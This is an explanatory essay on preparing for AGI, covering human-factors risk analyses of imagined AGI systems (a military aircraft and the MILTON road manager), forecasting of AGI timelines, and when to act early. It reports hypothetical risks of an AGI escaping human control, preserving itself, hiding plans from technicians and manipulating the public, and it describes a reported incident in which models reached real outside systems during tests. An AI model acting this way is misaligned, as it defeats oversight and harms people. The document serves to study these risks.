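Each item is a node. Analysts look for risks by "breaking" the nodes one at a time. They suppose that an object has failed, the system performs a function badly, or the system ignores a value, and they follow the lines to see what else would go wrong.

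Suppose, as a simplified example, that one of the aircraft's purposes is to destroy military targets and one of its values is to avoid civilian deaths. An analyst breaks the second node, so that the AGI gives civilian lives no weight. All the equipment still works, so an engineer who checked only for faulty components would pass the aircraft as safe. It can still find and destroy its target, perhaps more reliably than before, because it has one less thing to consider. Salmon, Hancock and Carden described this danger in 2019, when they imagined a military drone that wiped out a whole community to make sure of killing its target.

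The analyst can then look for controls of each kind. The developer might have to show how the AGI behaves when its goals conflict, the AGI might have limits that no mission can override, and the air force might require a person to approve every strike.

The 2022 study found that the most critical risks did not come from poor performance. They arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or when it became so intelligent that people could no longer manage it. Salmon and colleagues sorted the risks in the 2024 study into five categories:

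- sub-optimal performance, where the system does its job badly
- goal alignment, where it pursues goals that conflict with what people want
- super-intelligence, where its abilities exceed what people can manage
- over-control, where there is too much control
- enfeeblement, where people grow weaker or less capable through relying on it

They thought existing defence design procedures could deal with most of the performance risks, but conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence. This distinction matters for timing because an air force can handle familiar faults with its existing staff and procedures, while the new kinds of risk need research first.

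### Breaking the links in an imagined road system

McLean and colleagues applied the second method to another imagined AGI, MILTON, which a government would own and use to manage the roads of one Australian state from about 2050. MILTON would control driverless cars, road signs and surveillance systems, among other things, and a team of technicians would monitor it. Its goals would be to make the roads safe, efficient, and sustainable both environmentally and economically.

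The researchers designed this world in three online workshops. Six of them then met for two days and drew three networks. The task network contained five main tasks, such as monitoring the roads and managing public relations, which they divided into 37 smaller ones. The social network contained 33 "agents", including people, machines and organisations. The information network contained 41 pieces of information the agents would need. The researchers combined these networks to list what information had to pass between each pair of connected tasks or agents. One analyst then went through the links one at a time, asking what would happen if the information did not arrive, and colleagues reviewed the results.

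"Traffic status" is one of the 41 pieces of information. It has to pass from the task of monitoring the roads to the task of operating them. Otherwise, MILTON has to direct traffic without knowing where the traffic is, which could cause crashes and delays. The analysts would count this as one risk and record it under both safety and efficiency. Traffic status also has to pass from MILTON to the drivers of partly automated cars, who need it to choose a route. If that link breaks, drivers may head into a jam that MILTON knows about. This is a different risk and might need a different control, such as a backup radio service.

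The researchers found 363 risks in total. The table shows how many they recorded in each category. The counts add up to more than 363 because a risk could belong to several categories.

| Category of risk | Links between tasks | Links between agents | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
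| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |

These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous MILTON would be. Only 21 of the risks involve the loss of human control, but one such failure could matter more than hundreds of traffic jams. The totals also depend on how finely the researchers divided the system, since splitting a task in two creates more links that can break. Some results follow almost automatically from the method. The researchers recorded 362 of the 363 risks as obstacles to improving MILTON, the roads or both, as one would expect when each risk came from asking what happens if information is missing.

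Public relations was connected to every other main task, and the researchers had not seen it discussed as a risk in earlier work on AGI. If MILTON failed to explain its performance, the public might stop trusting it and demand its removal. The networks also suggested that MILTON would have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. It would have to influence them through apps, radio and social media, which could lead it to manipulate them. McLean and colleagues imagine, for example, a campaign to get human drivers off the roads.

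The risks to human control came from information that MILTON might withhold from its technicians, such as its plans, its reasons or figures that made it look bad. McLean and colleagues concluded that the technicians would need to see what MILTON was aware of and planning, as well as the state of the roads. Designers can work on this requirement long before they know how an AGI will work internally.

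At least one finding is useful even if nobody ever builds MILTON. The system would need good data on why crashes happen. Police reports today often focus on legal responsibility and leave out much of what would help prevent future crashes, so better reports would save lives.

### Whether analysts can foresee the risks of an unseen system

Some evidence suggests that these methods can be used for prediction. *Pathways to Failure?* describes an exploratory study that used work domain analysis to predict accidents at railway level crossings and identified various ways a train and a road user could collide. But level crossings have been around for a long time, and the researchers could draw on existing knowledge of accidents there. Hugo (2015), in *Work Domain Analysis Methodology for Development of Operational Concepts for Advanced Reactors*, comes closer to the problem of AGI by adapting the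 method for new kinds of nuclear plant, for which designers had only uncertain and incomplete information. Even so, a new reactor obeys known physics and its operators' work resembles that of operators elsewhere, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AGI would behave.

With either method, analysts will miss any risk that depends on a node or link they left out of the model. Collingridge described this ignorance, and a longer list of risks does not remove it, because nobody can tell how much is still missing.

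Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks in the MILTON study. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that no experts on AGI road management exist, because nobody is developing such a system. That is reasonable for the study as a whole, but traffic engineers could have checked the tasks and AI developers could have commented on MILTON's abilities. A second team could also repeat the exercise independently. If it found very different risks, that would show that the results depend heavily on who does the analysis.

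The description of the social network is also inconsistent. According to the paper, the network included only links between MILTON and the other agents. With 33 agents, that allows at most 64 one-way links, but the paper reports 546. The restriction may have applied only to the search for risks.

As a rough comparison, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the environment was real.

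This resembles what Salmon and colleagues found for the imagined aircraft in 2022. The models did their assigned task well, and the harm came from what they disregarded while doing it. Information about the true state of the test also never reached the models from the people running it, which is the kind of failure the broken-links method is used to find.

However, the resemblance is only weak evidence for the methods. Researchers had worried about machines that pursue a goal at the expense of everything else long before 2022. Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is an AI that uses up the earth's resources to make paper clips. The incidents therefore support an old concern more than a new way of finding risks. The MILTON study also left out the risks of connecting the AGI to the internet, and that connection was essential to what happened in Anthropic's tests. Szilard's patent had a similar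 weakness, because its mechanism was mistaken.

Early analysis seems better at identifying broad kinds of danger than at predicting how they will happen. That is enough to decide what to study and what kinds of tests to prepare, but it is not a good basis for detailed duties, because a rule against the 363 listed risks would not cover a risk the analysts missed.

### Slow methods and unfinished controls

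The group's members have pointed out that their methods may be too slow. McLean wrote in 2023 that most HFE methods give a static picture of a system and often take a long time to apply, while an AGI might learn and improve quickly. The MILTON study shows how much work is involved. Adding one agent to a network of 33 creates up to 66 new one-way links, and analysts have to decide what information each link in use carries and what would happen without it. If the AGI then learned a new task, they would have to revise the networks again.

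McLean proposed combining HFE methods with computer simulations. In agent-based modelling, for example, a researcher gives many simulated individuals simple rules and watches what happens when they interact. Analysts could then run a scenario thousands of times with small changes. Carden suggested using AI for some of the analysis. Both ideas would make the work faster, but a simulation depends on its designers' assumptions about how an AGI behaves.

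Read raised the more basic problem that people might be unable to monitor a superintelligent system through any display that human designers could build, and the AGI might design its own displays. She thought traditional ideas about workload and usability would then matter less, and ideas about whole systems would matter more. If she is right, some of the discipline's early work will not stay useful for long.

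Researchers have made slower progress on controls than on lists of risks. The 2019 article called for immediate work on controls for developers, for the AGI and for its surroundings. In 2023 McLean and colleagues wrote that more research was needed to develop controls for the risks they had found. In 2024 Salmon and colleagues again called for work on the same three sets of controls. The final step in the original plan, adding new controls to a model and checking that the hazards had gone, would be the most useful to a regulator or a developer.

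Salmon's February 2025 article, *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, discusses AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision and are closer to the systems companies now deploy. He argues that interactions between different AI systems will become more important as agents spread, and that few researchers have examined them. Controls should therefore cover all the interactions in a system as well as each AI. McLean and colleagues, from Salmon's own group, acknowledged that they had left out interactions between agents other than MILTON and so could not find any risks from them.

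*The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, a recent preprint, applies HFE to the problem of giving an AGI acceptable goals. It reinterprets well-known AI thought experiments as cases of two familiar automation problems. In an automation surprise, a machine does something its operator did not expect. In a mode error, an operator acts as if the machine were in one mode when it is in another. The incidents at Anthropic look rather like mode errors with the roles reversed, since the models behaved as if they were in a simulation when they were not.

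The preprint also proposes displays that would show operators how close an AGI was to the limits of safe behaviour, and it recommends the strict procedures used by organisations that cannot risk learning by trial and error. Stanton instead advises introducing AGI step by step and reversing any step that goes wrong. That works if early mistakes are small enough to survive, but the preprint's approach is safer if even one mistake could be disastrous. The preprint treats control of an AGI as a hierarchy in which each level supervises the one below. McLean had warned in 2023 that future systems would probably be organised as networks and that hierarchical methods might not suit them.

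## Planning without knowing the date: RAND's 2026 framework

Neville Stanton wanted human-factors researchers to start early whether AGI was near or far. A government that agrees with him still has to divide money and staff among measures that take different lengths of time to prepare. In their 2026 study of this problem for RAND, Sarma and colleagues reviewed methods for forecasting AGI, found no date reliable enough to plan around, and asked what decision-makers should do without one.

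GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the text from the researchers' outlines, and the researchers corrected the drafts over dozens of exchanges. Some drafts cited papers that did not exist, so each co-author checked every reference. The team saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but watched for blind spots the models might share.

The study contains at least one inconsistency. It describes "high-level machine intelligence", the milestone in the best-known survey, in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. The second milestone is much easier to reach, and the survey's 2047 estimate is for the first.

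### How far the forecasts moved

Several forecasting methods now give earlier dates for AGI than they once did, as these examples from Sarma and colleagues show. The years in brackets are when the forecasters made each estimate.

| Source | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
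| Surveys of AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | AGI by the site's own, fairly easy criteria | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (2026) |
| Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model | Transformative AI | About 2050 (2020) | About 2040 (2022) |

Cotra's model uses biological quantities, such as the processing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. It then estimates when developers will be able to afford that much.

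Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift toward earlier dates and the growth in computing power and investment as highly robust signals. They give specific dates their lowest rating. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not whether it accurately predicts AGI.

One reason for the low rating is that AGI, as the study defines it, has not arrived, so nobody can check a forecaster's record on it. Someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may be bad at predicting a unique event decades away. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and like past forecasts that had failed. It also found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. The 2047 estimate was 24 years ahead when researchers gave it, so it still fits that pattern even after moving 13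 years.

Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the 69-year gap between the two survey milestones to the time it takes to put a technology to work in the economy, but they also cite the gap as an example of how the framing of a question changes the answer.

The shift toward earlier predicted dates may be weaker evidence than RAND's rating suggests. RAND treats agreement among separate methods as a reason for confidence, yet acknowledges that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Investment is not independent evidence either, because the firms that spend the most often make the boldest predictions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. Because forecasts, company predictions and investment influence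 one another, their agreement should count for less than it would if they were independent.

### Forecasts from later in 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80 per cent. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

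The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AGI much sooner. Its members often forecast the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the group published in August, gives a simple method for such estimates. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

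Other plausible inputs give quite different dates. If the doubling time is three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the automated coder arrives in late 2027. If AI currently makes engineers only 1.04 times faster, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, the speedup minus one has to grow from 0.04 to 19. At five months per doubling, that takes until spring 2030. The group also admitted that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their beliefs.

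Three months later the group revised its forecasts sharply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of this happening by November was below 4 per cent. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

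A surprise that large is evidence that AI is advancing faster than the group had thought, but also that its model was poor. Lifland and colleagues accept this and have not settled on an explanation.

The panel made its forecasts before METR's estimate and counted only a product on sale at a limited price. These differences explain some of the gap, but not all of it. The panel's answers imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35 per cent chance of something similar by the end of 2027.

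Recent experience counts somewhat against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting political questions) mostly underestimated progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

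However, Todd also found that forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of its economic effects can therefore be wrong in different ways, which matters when choosing what should trigger a policy.

### The asymmetry of costs

Sarma and colleagues begin with the common argument that being unprepared does more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators may respond chaotically. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff, but it could use them in the meantime.

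They then give the case against relying too heavily on short timelines. Money spent on a speculative danger is unavailable for present problems. A premature rule can burden small firms more than large ones, obstruct open-source developers, and stop people from using current AI for defence. It can also discourage research, and the discoveries lost as a result can't be counted. These harms are spread thinly and appear late, so people may overlook them when weighing them against a vivid disaster. Taken far enough, the argument from asymmetry can justify almost any precaution, because a supporter can always cite a small chance of catastrophe.

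The argument is much stronger for capacity, such as testing facilities, than for binding rules, whose mistakes are harder to correct. Sarma and colleagues propose looking first for measures that would be worth having in many different futures.

### Which measures depend on the date

The measures that Sarma and colleagues call robust across scenarios include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. These are mostly forms of capacity, and they are meant to stay useful even if AGI comes from a technology unlike today's. Timeline-contingent measures make sense only if AGI arrives within a certain period. For example, imposing strict safety requirements in the near future makes sense if AGI will arrive soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it will arrive later. Sarma and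 colleagues want officials to state their assumptions about timing and reconsider them as evidence comes in.

Other RAND researchers reached similar conclusions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize measures that prevent a strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and should keep as many long-term options open as possible. Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, propose that the European Union produce an official report on AGI, ideally within six months, to give governments as long as possible to act on it. Such a report would be an agenda, and very little would be lost by producing it if AGI turned out to be far away.

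Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that people often confuse. A capability first exists inside a company, then companies build it into widely used products, and finally it changes the economy or the balance of power between countries. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads faster; ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users in two months.

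Different policies should respond to different stages:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before its release. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Officials should assume the shorter plausible timelines, though they also need to consider how hard it would be to use the ability in practice.
- Support for research, training and infrastructure should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
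- Employment policy can respond to measurable effects on jobs, wages and productivity.

A government can wait for job losses before it pays out more unemployment insurance, but it may need years to pass the laws, find the money and set up retraining, so it has to prepare the response before the losses appear.

The advice on research is harder to accept as a policy for every timeline, because public support for AI research may bring AGI closer and leave less time for everything else. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and may speed up development.

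### Triggers without automatic responses

Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on tripwires, where a government decides in advance that a certain event, such as an AI passing a particular test, will trigger a stronger measure. AI has already passed professional examinations and achieved top scores on tests that their designers expected to remain difficult for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. People struggle to choose a meaningful threshold in advance, they argue about its significance when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

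The study nevertheless recommends clear triggers that would prompt officials to review their plans without committing them to a particular response. One is an AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

A review is easier to agree on than an automatic rule, and the NIH used regular reviews to loosen its guidelines on recombinant DNA. But officials can hold a review and then do nothing, as they did after the examinations. The AI companies' safety thresholds raise the same problem. A trigger would have more force if a named body had to publish a decision by a deadline and already had the power to act on it.

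Officials would also need information about the automation of AI research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant sign of rapid progress. The companies have the best data on it. Such evidence can matter a great deal, as when METR's estimate for Anthropic became the largest single reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision.

### When preparation comes too late

When the RAND study appeared, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues admit that, if this is right, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. They say most of their proposals for better forecasting will not matter on the shortest timelines. They call the possibility a reason for urgency.

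Urgency helps only with measures that people can speed up. A government might hire outside experts in a few months, but it can't train a generation of specialists in that time. Sarma and colleagues also call the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". This is true for someone deciding whether to take AGI seriously, but a three-year project started at the end of 2026 would finish in time only if the later date is right.

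### A simple test of "regardless of timelines"

A small calculation shows when an early start is worth its cost. It is an illustration, and its values for costs and benefits are invented. Let:

- F(t) be the chance that AGI has arrived by year t
- L be the lead time of a measure, in years
- w be the number of years a government might wait before starting
- B be the benefit of having the measure ready when AGI arrives
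- C be the extra cost of starting early, including the expected cost of mistakes

A government that starts now will be ready in year now + L. If it waits, it will be ready in year now + w + L. It should start now if:

[F(now + w + L) − F(now + L)] × B > C

Suppose a testing laboratory takes three years to set up, and in 2026 a government is deciding whether to start immediately or wait five years. The laboratory would be ready in 2029 or in 2034. Starting early helps only if AGI arrives between those years, because neither plan would be ready before 2029 and both would be ready after 2034. The expression in square brackets is the chance that AGI arrives in that period.

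With B = 100 and C = 5, the government needs that chance to be more than 5 percentage points.

| Chance of AGI before an early start is ready | Chance of AGI before a delayed start is ready | Expected gain from starting now | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 35% | 50% | 15 | Start now |
| 2% | 4% | 2 | Wait |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | Break even |

In the second case, AGI is probably too far away for the delay to matter. In the last case, AGI will probably arrive before the laboratory is ready, whatever the government does.

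The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a rough real example. Multiplying the panel's 80 per cent by its later percentages gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. If the first 20 points are spread evenly from 2026, the chance rises by about 1.5 points a year. It rises by nearly 8 points during a five-year delay, so the government should start now. It rises by between 4 and 5 points during a three-year delay, so waiting is slightly better if C is still 5. But C should fall with a shorter delay, because the government saves fewer years of running costs. If each year of an early start costs 1 unit, starting now is better for either delay.

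The answer is different for a binding rule with the same benefit but an extra cost of 30. On the panel's figures, an early start would be worthwhile only if the government were considering a delay of at least about 18 years. A well-designed rule might have a larger benefit than a laboratory, but its supporters would have to show this.

Several participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that the trend toward earlier forecasts strengthened the case for early planning. In the model, it does so as long as most of the added probability falls after the planned measure would be ready. If it falls earlier, a slow measure loses value. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, even a measure started in December 2026 and ready a year later would have a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being too late.

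A shorter lead time can restore the value of starting now. Suppose a government in the break-even case finds a simpler version of its laboratory, which would be ready when the chance of AGI was 50 per cent if work started now, and 75 per cent if it was delayed. Starting now would then be worth 25 units instead of 5. When AGI may be close, a quick and imperfect measure can be better than a thorough one.

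The calculation also shows why the argument from asymmetry can justify too much. If B is 10,000 instead of 100, a difference of 0.05 percentage points is enough to justify starting, and even the example with 2 and 4 per cent strongly favours it. Anyone who thinks being unprepared means catastrophe will support almost every measure, unless they consider just as seriously whether the measure itself could cause great harm.

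Early work at least breaks even on every timeline only if C is zero or less, which can happen when a measure has enough other uses to cover its cost. For example, a laboratory that finds security flaws in current AI may be worth having even if AGI never arrives. When a cheap measure's other uses don't cover its cost, starting early is still worthwhile over a broad middle range of timelines. It may not be worthwhile if the measure is expensive, or if AGI is very distant or almost here.

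The model leaves out several things. A late measure may still do some good, which reduces the advantage of starting early. A government that waits may learn how to design a better measure, and C should include this option value. AGI may also not arrive as a single event. Officials could replace AGI's arrival in the model with a particular danger, such as a serious attack using AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That could make early security work worthwhile even for someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist.

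### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should not base policy on probabilities like these. Its argument is about estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, but much of it applies to F(t). Forecasters can estimate a probability from similar past events or from a well-tested theory, but AGI has no close precedent and no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement. Nobody knows whose judgement to trust, and putting the number into a formula can make a guess look like a measurement.

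RAND's framework favours building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital with secure computers and good backups is safer from attackers whether or not they use AI, and whether AGI arrives in 2030 or never. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND publication, also calls for resilience and risk management to be at the centre of national AI strategy.

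Sarma and colleagues share many of these doubts, but argue that forecasts can be useful even when their probability estimates are poor. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose situations that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation, then work out a response. Governments could plan for an early AGI in the same way.

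Another reply is that a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state a number. If it decides to wait, it is acting as if the likely loss from delay is smaller than the cost of starting. Checking this doesn't require a precise forecast. With B = 100 and C = 5, the government only has to judge whether the chance of AGI in the years at stake is above or below 5 per cent. Forecasters who put that chance at 10 per cent and at 30 per cent would both advise starting. The objection is much stronger for an expensive measure, because those forecasters would disagree about whether to start it.

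Unreliable forecasts also do not justify assuming that AGI is far away. The errors Todd found were mostly underestimates of progress in test results, abilities and company revenue. The economy, however, has so far changed slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Resilience does not remove the problem of timing either. Hospitals need years to replace old computer systems, and a government with a limited budget has to decide which defences to improve first and how much to spend. Those decisions depend partly on which dangers it expects and how soon. Resilience also works best against harm that people can survive and repair. If a single failure could be irreversible, as some of the human-factors researchers feared, the ability to recover would offer little protection, and governments would also need ways to prevent it.

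## What can be left for later, and for AI to solve

A government that cannot prepare for everything might leave some problems to its successors, who will know more about AGI, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, and may have AI to help them. If an AI can soon do in a week what would take a ministry's staff a year, much of the staff's work today may be unnecessary.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept part of the argument for leaving problems to AI and offer a test for which problems it covers. They think that some problems other than alignment, which means making sure that AI does what people want, need work before a superintelligence could solve them. They disagree with people who think alignment is the only urgent problem. Those people expect a misaligned superintelligence to take over and make all other plans irrelevant, and an aligned one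 to solve the remaining problems itself. By AGI, MacAskill and Moorhouse mean AI that outperforms about 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

### A century of progress in ten years

Their case starts with the world's human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025 they estimated that the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year running one became roughly ten times cheaper and companies had about 2.5 times as much computing power for it. This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small share of the research. Once AI does as much as people do, which they think likely within two decades and possibly much sooner, total research effort would grow enormously.

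More effort does not produce proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easier discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. For technology to advance ten times as fast, S must first rise about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. S must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, to keep up as new discoveries become harder to make. Over a decade, the total increase is roughly 600-fold. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold.

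The paper's cautious forecast for the decade after AI matches human researchers is growth of 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in total. Its aggressive forecast is 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold in total. One passage gives the cautious total as ten billion-fold, which contradicts the paper's table, but either total is far above 10,000-fold.

People would have to cope with this progress without thinking any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

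MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions of such a period "grand challenges". Some concern control of AI, or of new weapons such as engineered diseases and swarms of insect-sized drones. A small group might use a loyal automated army to seize a country, and a regime might use AI to keep its values in force for centuries. Governments would also have to decide what rights, if any, digital minds should have, and who may claim resources in space. Competition could push countries to neglect safety, and persuasive AI could damage public debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count missing out on the benefits as a failure, and they expect some challenges that nobody has imagined.

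### A test for what can wait

Under their test, people can leave a problem to aligned superintelligence only if the problem will not arise before the superintelligence does. Political takeovers may fail this test. A politician or company head might use an AI of intermediate ability to seize power. The more capable AI that came later would then belong to that person, and nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power.

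Leaving a problem for AI also requires that the opportunity to deal with it last until AI can help. Early norms can become precedents. For example, the norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons may affect how large their drone armies become. Other measures are slow because treaties can take years to negotiate, political terms last for years, and officials need time to learn a subject.

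Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose each has an even chance of winning everything and values resources by their square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. A guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to each country, while an even chance of everything is worth 0.5, so both should agree. Once one country has won, it has no reason to give up everything, which is worth 1, for half, which is worth 0.71.

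The agreement also depends on neither side being too confident. A country that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning will want at least 81 per cent of the total (0.9 squared). If both countries are that confident, no division will satisfy them, and the chance to agree is lost before either has built anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises would be very hard to make credible. They suggest that AI could help, but then the early agreement would depend on later technology.

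Early work can also improve the help that AI eventually gives. When the paper was written, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best public models. Governments can change their procurement rules and train staff before AI advice becomes critical. Developers can decide in advance what an AI should do if, for example, a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution.

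### Space probes and new drugs

The ownership of other solar systems may be a risky question to leave for later, even though advanced AI would probably exist well before anyone could settle them. Once settlement became possible, it might happen quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. They also think a settled star system might be easy to defend, which would make the first claims permanent.

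The chance to prevent a race may come much earlier. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, a forecast based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. If they are right, negotiators will soon set precedents that could last into a period of very fast progress. No country yet knows that it will be the one able to launch the probes, which should make agreement easier.

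Space settlement therefore passes the test for early action, but only a small part of the work is urgent. One proposal is to require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system, which would leave the question of ownership to people who will have better advice. The proposed limits on resources closer to Earth could be temporary, or could apply only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

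The search for new drugs can be left for AI. Suppose a laboratory finds two promising molecules a year by hand, and in four years AI starts finding 2,000 a year. The laboratory will have found eight by then, which AI could match in a day and a half. Those eight might help patients in the meantime, but the search sets no precedent, and the molecules can still be found later.

Clinical trials are different, because doctors may have to watch patients for months or years. Work on faster trials might pass the test even though the search for molecules fails it, so governments should apply the test to particular tasks rather than whole fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, but they would still like a few people to become experts in case it affects other problems.

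### Direction first, details later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written well before AI could offer much help, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people are near-sighted about the future. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to AI safety and then find that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done too early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

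Other work is worth more when done early. A group heading in the wrong direction benefits most from changing course soon. People usually take a degree early in their careers so that they have longer to use what they learn. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting others to a cause might produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended that people trying to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, spend more of the next decade on direction, skills and growth. Most research on specific risks could come afterwards.

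That decade ended in 2024. Ord had relied on a survey whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, and that Ord cannot rule it out within nine months. By transformative AI, Ord meant AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. By his 2014 reasoning, a larger share of the work should now be on specific risks.

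Ord's distinction also helps pick out the useful parts of other early programmes. The human-factors researchers' list of 363 risks from an imagined road system is much more vulnerable to near-sightedness than the skills they gained by making it, because trained researchers can move to a new problem if the first one proves unimportant.

### Why unlikely early dates deserve attention

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more of the specific research immediately. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on its safety can help, so each of them may make a larger difference than if it arrives late, when many others will have had time to contribute.

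He compared an extra unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with one aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. In his first model:

value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = p × n × r

- p is the chance that AI arrives in the early period divided by the chance that it arrives in the late one
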